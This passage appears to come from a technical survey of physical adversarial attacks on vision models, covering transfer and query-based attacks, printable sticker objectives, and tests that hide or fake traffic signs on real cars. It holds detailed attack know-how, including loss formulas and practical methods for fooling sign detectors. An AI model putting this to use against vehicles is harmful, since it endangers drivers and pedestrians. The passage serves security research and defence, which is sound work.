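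Two separately trained networks can agree this much because they learn from similar data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that the fragile features are real patterns in the data, any network trained on that data for accuracy is likely to find many of them. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with toy networks suggest that similar data can also lead networks to arrange their features in the same way, so that the same features interfere with each other.

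#### How far attacks transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They computed most of the perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They limited the change to each pixel to 16/255. The targets included vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into tiles and learns which tiles to relate.

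The plain attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in ten small steps. It fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of 1,000 images, but the target, a standard vision transformer (ViT), on only 7.5%. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 less often (49.2%) but ViT more often (11.9%). Repeated steps evidently fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

Most improvements are meant to make the perturbation depend less on details specific to one surrogate model. Momentum adds a share of the earlier gradients to each new one, so the perturbation keeps moving in directions that stay useful from step to step. Input variation computes the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image, which makes the perturbation depend less on the exact position of each pixel. An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. If each model's gradient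 is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, averaging over k models preserves the shared part and shrinks the independent part by a factor of about √k.

The table gives the share of images that each network mislabelled in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (a surrogate) | Swin (a transformer) | ViT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
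| With momentum | 99.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| With momentum and four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| Best input-variation method | 99.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

The best method, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations. Methods that average many gradients need much more computation, but an attacker preparing a perturbation in advance usually has time for it.

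How an ensemble's surrogate models are combined seems to matter less than which models it contains. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) describes a shift from simply averaging the surrogates' outputs to using weights that adapt during the attack. Wang and colleagues also recommend adaptive weights, but their results give this little support. Simple averaging scored 66.8% over all the targets, while four more elaborate ways of combining the same surrogates scored between 59.7% and 67.1%. A method that sampled many variants of a surrogate reached 74.1%.

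These rates count every wrong label, including any that the target would have given the unaltered image. This matters most for weaker classifiers. An adversarially trained target mislabelled 39.7% of the images from the plain attack and 40.6% of those from the attack with momentum, so it would probably have made most of these errors on the unaltered images too.

Transfer also depends on direction. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks transferred much less successfully from a convolutional network to a vision transformer than the other way around. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design might therefore do better to include a transformer among the surrogates.

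Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but can make it a better surrogate for attacking other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs this way and compared a selection of them with ordinary versions. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13.2% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. For ordinary targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%. This is probably because adversarial training pushes different models toward the same robust features, so an attack on one model's features also works on another's. A developer who publishes a robust model may therefore give attackers a better surrogate for attacking other robust models.

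Targeted attacks transfer much less well, because the attacked model has to make one particular mistake. In Wang and colleagues' tests, four input-variation methods designed for targeted attacks succeeded on ViT between 0.9% and 23.0% of the time, while a method designed for untargeted attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. Against the adversarially trained model, eight of the nine methods scored 0.2% or less, although OPS reached 45.2%. An attacker without access to the model can therefore make a classifier misread a sign much more easily than make it read a chosen speed limit.

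All these experiments used image classifiers and digital changes. They don't show how often a printed patch computed on one detector will fool another.

### Queries alone

With no useful surrogate, the attacker can fall back on estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time. The more accurate, two-sided version takes two queries per value:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [ J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here J(x) is the loss on image x, h is a small change, and eᵢ is an image with 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each needs two queries, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. At 20 frames a second, that takes more than four hours. A ten-step attack would take almost two days, and the target would have to behave the same way throughout.

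Practical methods therefore give up some accuracy. One method changes blocks of pixels together. Blocks of eight by eight pixels reduce the image to 2,352 values, so the estimate takes 4,704 queries, or just under four minutes. Another method changes the whole image in a random direction, measures the slope along it, and averages the results over several directions. Fifty directions need only 100 queries, but the estimate is very noisy. Random search does not estimate the gradient. It proposes a change, keeps it if the score moves in the direction the attacker wants, and tries another. Keen Lab's particle swarm is a more organised version of random search.

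Most of these methods need the target's scores. If the attacker sees only the final label, most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label switches. A car's dashboard usually shows even less. It might display a speed limit but not the model's confidence in it, and object tracking can make the result depend on earlier frames. An attacker without access to the car's computer also has to change something in front of the camera for every query. Keen Lab could search efficiently because the team already had access to the car's computer and could read the rain score.

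Attackers can also create images by querying a model that is easy to access, then use those images to attack a model that is harder to access. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reports that images from its query-based attack transferred better than those from other query-based attacks. The targets included convolutional networks, transformers, models trained to resist attack, and state-space models, a recent design that processes an image as a sequence.

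### Whether secrecy protects a model

Secrecy makes an attack harder. Keen Lab had complete control of the Autopilot computer and still could not compute a gradient. An attacker who relies on transfer instead has little control over which mistake the target makes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that commercial sign readers are closed-source and that no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering them. In their tests, published attacks succeeded in 6.67% of combinations on commercial cars, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. They attribute part of this gap to the way the cars remember signs, which would protect a car even if its model were public, so the gap does not measure the effect of secrecy alone.

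In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. A carmaker that relies on keeping its model secret is treating the model's parameters as the key. They make a poor key because every car with the same software contains them, and the maker can't replace them without supplying a different model. An attacker can buy one of these cars, develop an attack on it, and use the result against all the others. A software update may interrupt this, but the new model has probably learned from much of the same data, so old perturbations may still transfer.

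Hiding the gradient has also failed as a defence. Awad and colleagues describe early defences that hid it deliberately but gave a false sense of security, because attackers who knew about them could get around them. Tesla's integer arithmetic, used for speed, similarly obscured the gradient, but attackers still found a perturbation with a particle swarm. The false-lane attack didn't require a gradient, only the correct guess that the car would accept a few marks as a line.

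Secrecy also harms safety, because outside researchers can't measure how a closed model responds to the strongest attacks. A carmaker can reasonably keep a model's parameters private to slow attackers down, but it should test the model as though the parameters were public.

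## Making a perturbation survive printing, distance and light

An attacker who changes the scene cannot directly control pixel values. The printer, the light and the camera all alter the perturbation before the model receives it, and even very small alterations can undo it. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), an ordinary digital perturbation made a classifier label a picture of a cat "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat".

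The linear model from earlier shows one reason a small shift can weaken a perturbation. The perturbation works because the change to each input has the right sign for that input's weight. If it lands one pixel to the side, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead. When neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the effects mostly cancel out, as they do when the signs of the changes are random.

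On the road, the perturbation also has to get through these obstacles, most of which Eykholt and colleagues list:

- **Resolution:** A camera can't record changes that are too faint or too fine, and a distant sign covers only a few pixels.
- **Distance and angle:** Both change continuously as the car approaches, which resizes and slants the pattern.
- **Lighting:** Sun, shade and weather change the brightness and colour of the whole sign.
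- **Ink:** Even the colours that a printer can produce come out with some error.
- **Background:** The scene behind the sign, which the attacker can't alter, changes with the viewpoint.

Some perturbations survive printing even when they were not designed to. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. They also defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model labels correctly again after a transformation such as printing and photographing.

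But these conditions were easy. The phone pointed almost straight at the page in normal indoor light, and software used printed markers to warp each photo back into a square of the original size, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle. Neither this test nor Crawford and colleagues' purely digital 2026 test included a camera moving toward an object.

### The 2017 dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera made the threat small. A perturbation might fool a detector from one distance, but the detector would identify the sign correctly from most others, so a majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

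In one study, researchers photographed real stop signs, altered the images with three standard attacks on YOLO, a widely used object detector, and printed them on office paper. They then photographed the prints and measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that no longer fool the detector after printing and rephotographing. For the iterative attack, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, the rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run, it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and was correct in the rest.

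Lu and colleagues' results are weaker than their paper's title suggests. YOLO detected only 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. The iterative attack cut detection from 65% to 29% at 0.5 metres. It made almost no difference at 1.5 metres (27% against 28%), but YOLO was already missing most of the signs at that distance. Lu and colleagues also attacked a sign classifier, but they scored those prints with YOLO too, so that part of the experiment measured transfer to a different model.

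More importantly, none of the three attacks accounted for changes of view. The paper left open whether a perturbation could be constructed to work under most viewing conditions. Athalye constructed one for digital images the following week by computing it over many random sizes, rotations and positions at once. The stop-sign stickers followed the same month.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the stickered signs (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

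Lu and colleagues attributed the original result to the way the images were cropped. Cutting each frame closely around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier always received nearly the same picture. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears at shifting positions within the box, along with some of the background. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where an attacker may need to change fewer pixels. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

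Two months later, three of the same researchers produced such an attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used several videos of a camera approaching a stop sign to compute patterns that covered the whole sign. They added the patterns to video frames digitally, then printed the patterns, stuck them onto a real sign and drove past it. The table gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN still detected the sign.

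| Pattern | Added digitally | Printed | Unaltered sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, large change | 1 of 110 (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second, large change | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, extreme change | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The first two patterns worked almost perfectly as digital changes but barely at all in print. The unaltered sign was smaller, which may be why the detector found it less often than the first altered one. Only the extreme pattern clearly worked on the road, and its success depended on the background. With a brighter print of that pattern, the detector found the sign in 1 of 35 frames against trees, but in 22 of 24 close-up frames against the sky. Patterns confined to one part of the sign rarely worked, even digitally.

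In 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* and *ShapeShifter* reported physical attacks on detectors too (see the section on traffic signs), so the claim that drivers had no need to worry was wrong as a general statement. Lu and colleagues were still right that ordinary digital perturbations are fragile and that success on a cropped sign is weak evidence of success against a detector. The changes that did fool detectors were large and easy to see. *ShapeShifter* calls its own changes overt and notes that a person would probably notice them but still read the sign correctly.

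Lu and colleagues think the size of a perturbation matters because tiny ones work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance can break, while large ones produce patterns that the network recognises. In a test that supports this, halving each image's resolution and then restoring it let the detector find the sign again in all ten images with a tiny perturbation, but in only 1 of 40 with the extreme pattern.

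### The physical objective, term by term

An attacker can build the obstacles into the calculation. The starting point is the digital problem for a single image x and a chosen label y*, which is to find the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖ + J(f_θ(x + δ), y*)

The first term measures the size of the perturbation, and λ sets its weight. The second term is the model's loss for the label the attacker wants.

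#### Averaging over transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss on one image with an average over many possible views, a method they called expectation over transformation. In the notation used here, the second term becomes

E_{t∼T} [ J(f_θ(t(x + δ)), y*) ]

Here t is one transformation, such as a particular rotation, enlargement and change of brightness, and T is the range of transformations the attacker expects. The attacker can't try them all, so at each step they draw a random batch, compute the gradient for each transformation and use the average to update the perturbation. Over many steps, this removes changes to the image that help under only one transformation and keeps those that help under most.

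Optimizing the perturbation requires a gradient that passes back through the transformation. This is easy for simple rendering because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface, plus a constant. The chain rule can therefore carry the gradient from the picture back to the surface, even for a solid object that the camera sees from all sides.

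Making a perturbation robust requires larger changes to the input, and the linear example lets us calculate how much larger. Suppose the attacker doesn't know whether the perturbation will land exactly in place or one pixel off in any direction, which gives nine possible positions. Each change may then be multiplied by any of nine weights, so the attacker's best option is to choose its direction based on the sign that most of those weights share. The perturbation keeps about 27% of its full effect at each position, so each input must change by 6.2/255 to bring the score down to 0, compared with 1.7/255 for a single known position. Athalye and colleagues also found in practice that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

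The tests used Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, with randomly chosen target labels. For 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random digital transformations, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. For simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4%, and results varied much more from object to object than they did from image to image.

They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, in colour and took 100 photos of each from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photos and "turtle" in only 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photos and correctly in 10. The other wrong labels were often close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball, so the pattern had apparently given the objects features of the target class.

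The method doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work outside the range of conditions the attacker chose. For the printed objects, that range included every rotation and large changes in light, but the greatest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. When a car approaches a sign from 75 metres to 5, the greatest distance is 15 times the smallest. The turtle is therefore good evidence that a perturbation can survive changes in angle and light, but it provides little evidence about distance.

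#### Keeping the change on the object

The next two parts keep the perturbation on the object. The mask M works like the patch mask described earlier, and here it limits the perturbation to the object's surface.

The alignment function T_i fits the perturbation to the sign as it appears in photo i. If the sign is turned and far away, T_i turns and shrinks the perturbation to match. The attacker can then compute one sticker from many photos, because the gradient from each photo applies to the same points on the sign.

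#### Colours a printer can produce

For their eyeglass-frame attack of 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score. It compares every colour in the perturbation, R(δ), with a set P of colours the printer can reproduce:

NPS = Σ_{c ∈ R(δ)} Π_{p ∈ P} |c − p|

The attacker scores each colour by multiplying its distances to all the printable colours. A printable colour scores 0 because its distance to itself is 0. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1). Mid-grey (0.5) scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, light grey (0.9) scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white scores 0. Minimising the score pushes each colour toward one the printer can produce.

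Athalye and colleagues accounted for printing errors by adding random colour errors to the transformations, so that the attack would succeed whichever error occurred. This suits a printer like theirs, whose errors vary from one print to the next. The non-printability score instead assumes that the attacker can list the printable colours in advance.

#### Smooth patterns

The last term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Its usual form is the total variation,

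TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} √[ (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})² ]

which is 0 for a single flat colour and high for fine speckle. If a black dot and a white dot fall on the same camera pixel, the camera records grey and the contrast is lost. A broad dark area next to a broad light one survives from much further away.

Sharif and colleagues used this term for the eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), lists seven later studies that adopted it.

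With μ as the weight on smoothness, the whole physical objective is to minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + μ·TV(δ) + E_{xᵢ} [ J(f_θ(xᵢ + T_i(M·δ)), y*) ]

where the average now runs over many images xᵢ of the object. Every term except the last restricts the attacker, so a printable, smooth and small pattern has to make up for those limits by using features the model relies on heavily.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

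Eykholt and colleagues made the stop-sign stickers using a version of this objective called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, which has no smoothness term. Its images xᵢ include real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and synthetic variations in cropping, brightness and geometry.

Eykholt and colleagues argued that synthetic transformations alone can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues replied that photographing an object many times takes a lot of work, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach from flat signs to solid objects. Both points seem right, though taking the photographs is not much work for an attack on a stop sign.

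#### Finding where to put the stickers

The effect of a sticker depends on where it goes, so RP2 runs the calculation twice. In the first run, the mask covers the whole sign and the size penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Reducing a change by a given amount lowers this penalty equally whether the change is large or small. The calculation therefore removes changes that contribute little and leaves the rest concentrated in a few areas, where the classifier is most vulnerable.

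The attacker then draws a new mask over those areas, shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art. In a second run, the attacker recomputes the perturbation inside this mask using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. This penalises large individual changes heavily and no longer encourages the optimisation to leave most pixels untouched. Eykholt and colleagues made the stickers resemble graffiti because people expect vandalism on road signs and ignore it.

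#### The classifiers and the tests

The first classifier, LISA-CNN, had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It was trained on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a set of American road-sign images, and was 91% accurate on the set's test images. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate.

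The stationary tests used photographs of each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and the correct label to an unaltered sign from the same position. This rule excludes errors that the classifier would have made anyway.

In the drive-by tests, a car approached the sign on a straight road at up to 20 miles an hour while a phone on the car recorded video, starting about 250 feet away and ending when the car passed the sign. The researchers classified every tenth frame because they assumed a real car would not process them all. The table gives the share of images that received the target label.

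| Classifier | Change to the sign | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti-style stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Poster altering the arrow on a right-turn sign | Stop | 73.3% | not tested |
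| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers on a stop sign | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

With only 15 positions, each one accounts for almost seven percentage points, so 100% and 80% differ by three photographs. The attack with graffiti-style stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or less and four of them at 5 feet. A car that recognized the sign correctly only at that range would have little time to stop.

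The method also worked on other objects. One sticker made Inception-v3 label a microwave "phone" from nine of ten positions, and another made it label a coffee mug "cash machine" from ten of fourteen. The approach therefore doesn't depend on the two small sign classifiers, although these tests covered shorter distances.

#### What the tests leave out

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the pictures they had used to compute the attack, and Lu and colleagues objected mainly to this. Eykholt's group later repeated the test of the abstract stickers with partly random crops that always contained most of the sign. On average, LISA-CNN gave the target label in 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 60%, down from 100% and 80% in the stationary tests. The classifiers gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Exact cropping therefore helped the attacker choose the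 label, but the stickers still caused errors without it.

RP2's inventors tested it on their own small classifiers, and success on random crops doesn't show that the attack would fool a detector. The 84.8% success rate is per frame, and no car acted on the results.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would bother with adversarial stickers. An attacker with far less expertise could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs, because some blow down in the wind. This is a strong objection to treating stickers as an urgent danger. But a bagged or fallen sign also affects human drivers, so somebody is likely to report it, while a stickered sign that people can still read might stay in place for months.

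### Light, shadow and the lens

Attackers can also deliver perturbations by means other than print, using much the same objective but with different limits on what they can change.

An attacker can also project a pattern onto a sign instead of printing it. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes a projection attack for driving scenes called Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations. The attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and then off again, leaving no evidence on the sign. But the projected light only adds to the light already on the sign. A projector as bright as the surrounding light doubles the brightness of a white patch, while one a hundredth as bright adds only 1%, so projection is mainly a threat at dusk, at night or in deep shade.

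A shadow can only darken the surface. The attacker chooses its shape and position but has almost no control over its colour, so far fewer patterns are possible than with a printed sticker. However, shadows on road signs are so ordinary that nobody is likely to report one. In sunlight the shadow also moves during the day, so the attacker needs either a pattern that still works when it shifts slightly or an object that moves with the sun to keep the shadow in place.

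An infrared laser shone on a sign can add a coloured patch to a camera's image while the sign looks normal to a person standing beside it. People can't see near-infrared light, but many camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it. The attack's success therefore depends on the camera hardware as well as the model, and a suitable filter could stop it without any change to the software.

#### Stickers on the lens

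The attacker can also leave the scene alone and alter the camera. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a transparent film with a few small coloured dots over a lens. Because the dots are far too close to be in focus, each one appears as a large, faint blur. For a dot of colour γ, a pixel with value x becomes

(1 − α)·x + α·γ

where α is the dot's opacity at that pixel, highest at the centre and close to 0 further away. The same blurs appear in every image, so one pattern has to work for all views of the target object.

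The optics remove all fine detail, which severely restricts the attack. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot only makes the blur fainter. Li and colleagues therefore reversed the usual order. They printed dots first, photographed scenes with and without them, and then fitted the formula to the photographs, so the attack could use only dots they knew they could make. Without that restriction, a digital version made a classifier label street signs "projector" 83% of the time, but it needed colours they couldn't print and dots opaque enough to be noticeable.

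The printed film was tested on physical objects, with 1,000 video frames for each of five combinations of object and target label. The attacked classifier, ResNet-50, gave the target label in 52% of frames on average and the correct label in 27%. The attack worked best on a stop sign, which ResNet-50 labelled "guitar pick" in 605 frames and recognised in 194. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots, whereas the printed films had six.

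The paper gives no results for the same videos without the film, so awkward angles may have caused some of the lost accuracy. The share of frames given the target label is better evidence of the film's effect, since a bad angle alone would rarely lead the classifier to label a stop sign as a guitar pick.

This attack also targeted a classifier, and the camera was not part of a driving system. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* reports that a later lens attack, the Translucent Patch, was physically tested on a Tesla Model X with driver assistance. Someone who can reach the lens could also cover it, but the car may detect that, whereas a few faint blurs look much like dirt.

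## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition

The stop-sign stickers fooled classifiers, but cars normally recognize signs with detectors. To fool a detector, an attacker has to influence thousands of overlapping candidate sign locations as well as the label.

### Candidate boxes and a threshold

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the object detector YOLO v5 lays three grids over an image of 640 by 640 pixels, with 20, 40 and 80 cells to a side, and predicts three boxes for each cell. That makes 25,200 candidate boxes. For each one, the network outputs a position, the probability P that the box contains any object, and a probability V for each kind of sign. The box's score is P multiplied by the largest V, and Jia and colleagues counted a sign as detected if the score was above 0.25. The software then discards any box that largely overlaps one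 with a higher score.

Suppose a box over a stop sign has P = 0.8 and V = 0.9 for "stop", which gives a score of 0.72. Lowering P to 0.27 reduces the score to 0.24, and the box disappears. A hiding attack has to do this to every box that covers the sign, because one remaining box is enough for a detection. An appearing attack only has to raise one box's score above the threshold.

Detectors also use evidence from outside the sign, such as the pole and the road behind it, which an attacker can't change by putting stickers on the sign. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLO v3 outdoors and hid a stop sign in 76.6% of video frames when it had no pole, but in only 53% when it stood on one. The use of surrounding evidence can also help an attacker. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defending detectors, points out that a patch can hide an object it doesn't touch.

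### Losses for hiding and appearing

Most of the 25,200 boxes cover trees, sky or other cars, and their gradients are useless to the attacker. Jia and colleagues therefore paste the altered sign into a road photograph at a known position and keep only the relevant boxes. They measure how well a box fits the sign by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. For a hiding attack, they take the boxes that score above 0.5 on this measure and keep the k boxes with the highest P. They then minimise

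(c/k) · Σⱼ 1/(1 − Pⱼ) + ‖x − x′‖²

averaged over many backgrounds and transformations. The second term limits the change to the sign, and c sets the balance between the two. The first term is 100 for a box with P = 0.99, but only 2 for a box with P = 0.5, so the attack concentrates on the boxes that would be hardest to suppress.

For an appearing attack, they keep the k boxes that fit best and minimise

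(c/k) · Σⱼ 1/(Pⱼ · Vⱼ,y*)

where y* is the sign that the attacker wants the detector to report. If both probabilities are 0.1, the term is 100, and if both are 0.9, it is about 1.2. This loss doesn't limit the size of the change, because the attacker starts from random noise and there is no original sign to preserve.

Zhao and colleagues' hiding loss also targets features in the network's hidden layers. The loss is a weighted sum of the box's confidence, the probability of the sign and the inverse of D, the distance between these features for the altered and unaltered signs. Minimising the loss increases D, which disturbs the evidence for the sign before it reaches the output. Adding the distance term raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60% of frames. Pasting the sign into suitable road scenes instead of random backgrounds had a larger effect, raising the rate from 31% to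 53%.

Their appearing loss is

1 − C + β · Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

where C is the confidence of the box at the poster's position, p the predicted probabilities and y the desired ones. The poster itself contains one pattern inside another. From far away, the camera records the whole poster as a small object. Close up, the central pattern appears at about the same size and does the same job.

### SIB, FTE and the first tests on cars

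Later papers call these two sets of attacks SIB and FTE, after the titles of the papers that introduced them. Both worked from much further away than the first physical attacks on detectors. According to Zhao and colleagues, *ShapeShifter* worked at up to 12 metres, while the 2018 extension of RP2 to detectors could hide a sign at up to 9 metres and make one appear at up to 3. SIB worked at up to 25 metres.

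In SIB's road tests, a passenger filmed with a phone from a car moving at about 30 km/h. On a straight road, the hiding attack made YOLO v3 miss an altered stop sign in 72% of frames, and the appearing attack made it report a stop sign on a poster in 76%. The hiding attack worked better at long range and the appearing attack at short range. Jia and colleagues drove towards an altered 40 km/h sign at 20 to 30 km/h, and YOLO v5 missed it in 96.5% of frames. Their appearing attack succeeded in 60.5%. Their hiding attack also transferred well to four other detectors, with an average success rate of 89.8%, while the appearing attack's success rates ranged from 11.9% to 54.7%.

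These tests ran the detector on recorded video, but a few researchers had tested real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Jia and colleagues drove an unnamed new 2021 car past their altered signs, and it failed to display the 40 km/h limit.

In the best-known test on a real car, researchers at the security company McAfee used only a strip of black tape. They reported in February 2020 that the tape made the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. A Tesla that used the reading to set its cruise control began to speed up. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a person and that the camera was not designed to support driverless operation by itself. A newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly, and Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in its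 newer cars. Mobileye's first point is fair, since a change that also misleads people is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial perturbation. But a person who misread the sign would probably still doubt an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph road.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each of these tests covered at most one maker's system, so they couldn't show how widely the attacks work. Wang and colleagues measured this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits and one recognized both, which gave five recognition functions to attack.

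The team chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%). The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations across the five functions.

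The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Each car started about 50 metres away, farther than it could normally detect the sign, and approached at 5 mph. The team drove each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign.

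All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also displayed the altered signs on every run. The two exceptions were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. Each hid the stop sign in all three runs from the same car, the one that read both kinds of sign, but neither hid the speed-limit sign from it. FTE failed in every combination, although it was the only one of the three attacks whose inventors had reported success on a commercial car. They told Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once on the car they tested.

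Two successes in 30 is a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported average transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, or 51.6% overall.

### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Object tracking typically retains an object for less than three seconds, so it can't explain this behaviour. These three cars had stored the sign with its position and kept it until they passed that position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

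Storing a detected sign in memory is useful in ordinary driving, because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards and a lorry may block the view before the car gets there. It also makes hiding attacks much harder, because they fail if the car detects the sign at any point during the approach. Appearing attacks become easier, because one brief false detection stays in memory.

The table combines the memory tests with the attack results.

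| Function | Stored the sign | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Car 1 resisted all six attacks without storing signs. Two attacks kept Car 2 from detecting the stop sign for the whole approach, even though it did store signs. The detectors themselves must differ considerably in how they respond to these perturbations. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor, and their results don't support a much stronger claim.

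### From frames to encounters

A success rate averaged over frames is a poor predictor of whether an attack will work on a car with this kind of memory. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second half has a per-frame success rate of 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern never works, because the car has already stored the sign, while an appearing attack with the same pattern always does.

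Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the car normally starts to detect the sign, v its speed, and t the shortest detection time after which it stores the sign. The car travels a distance of v·t in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

chances to store it. A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so its system-level success rate is the product of its success rates at each one. An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every chance, so its success rate is 1 minus the product of the failure rates.

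Researchers usually measure an attack over a few distance ranges that don't match these chances. If there are n equal ranges, with per-frame success rates f₁ to fₙ, each range contains m/n chances, and the formulas become

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

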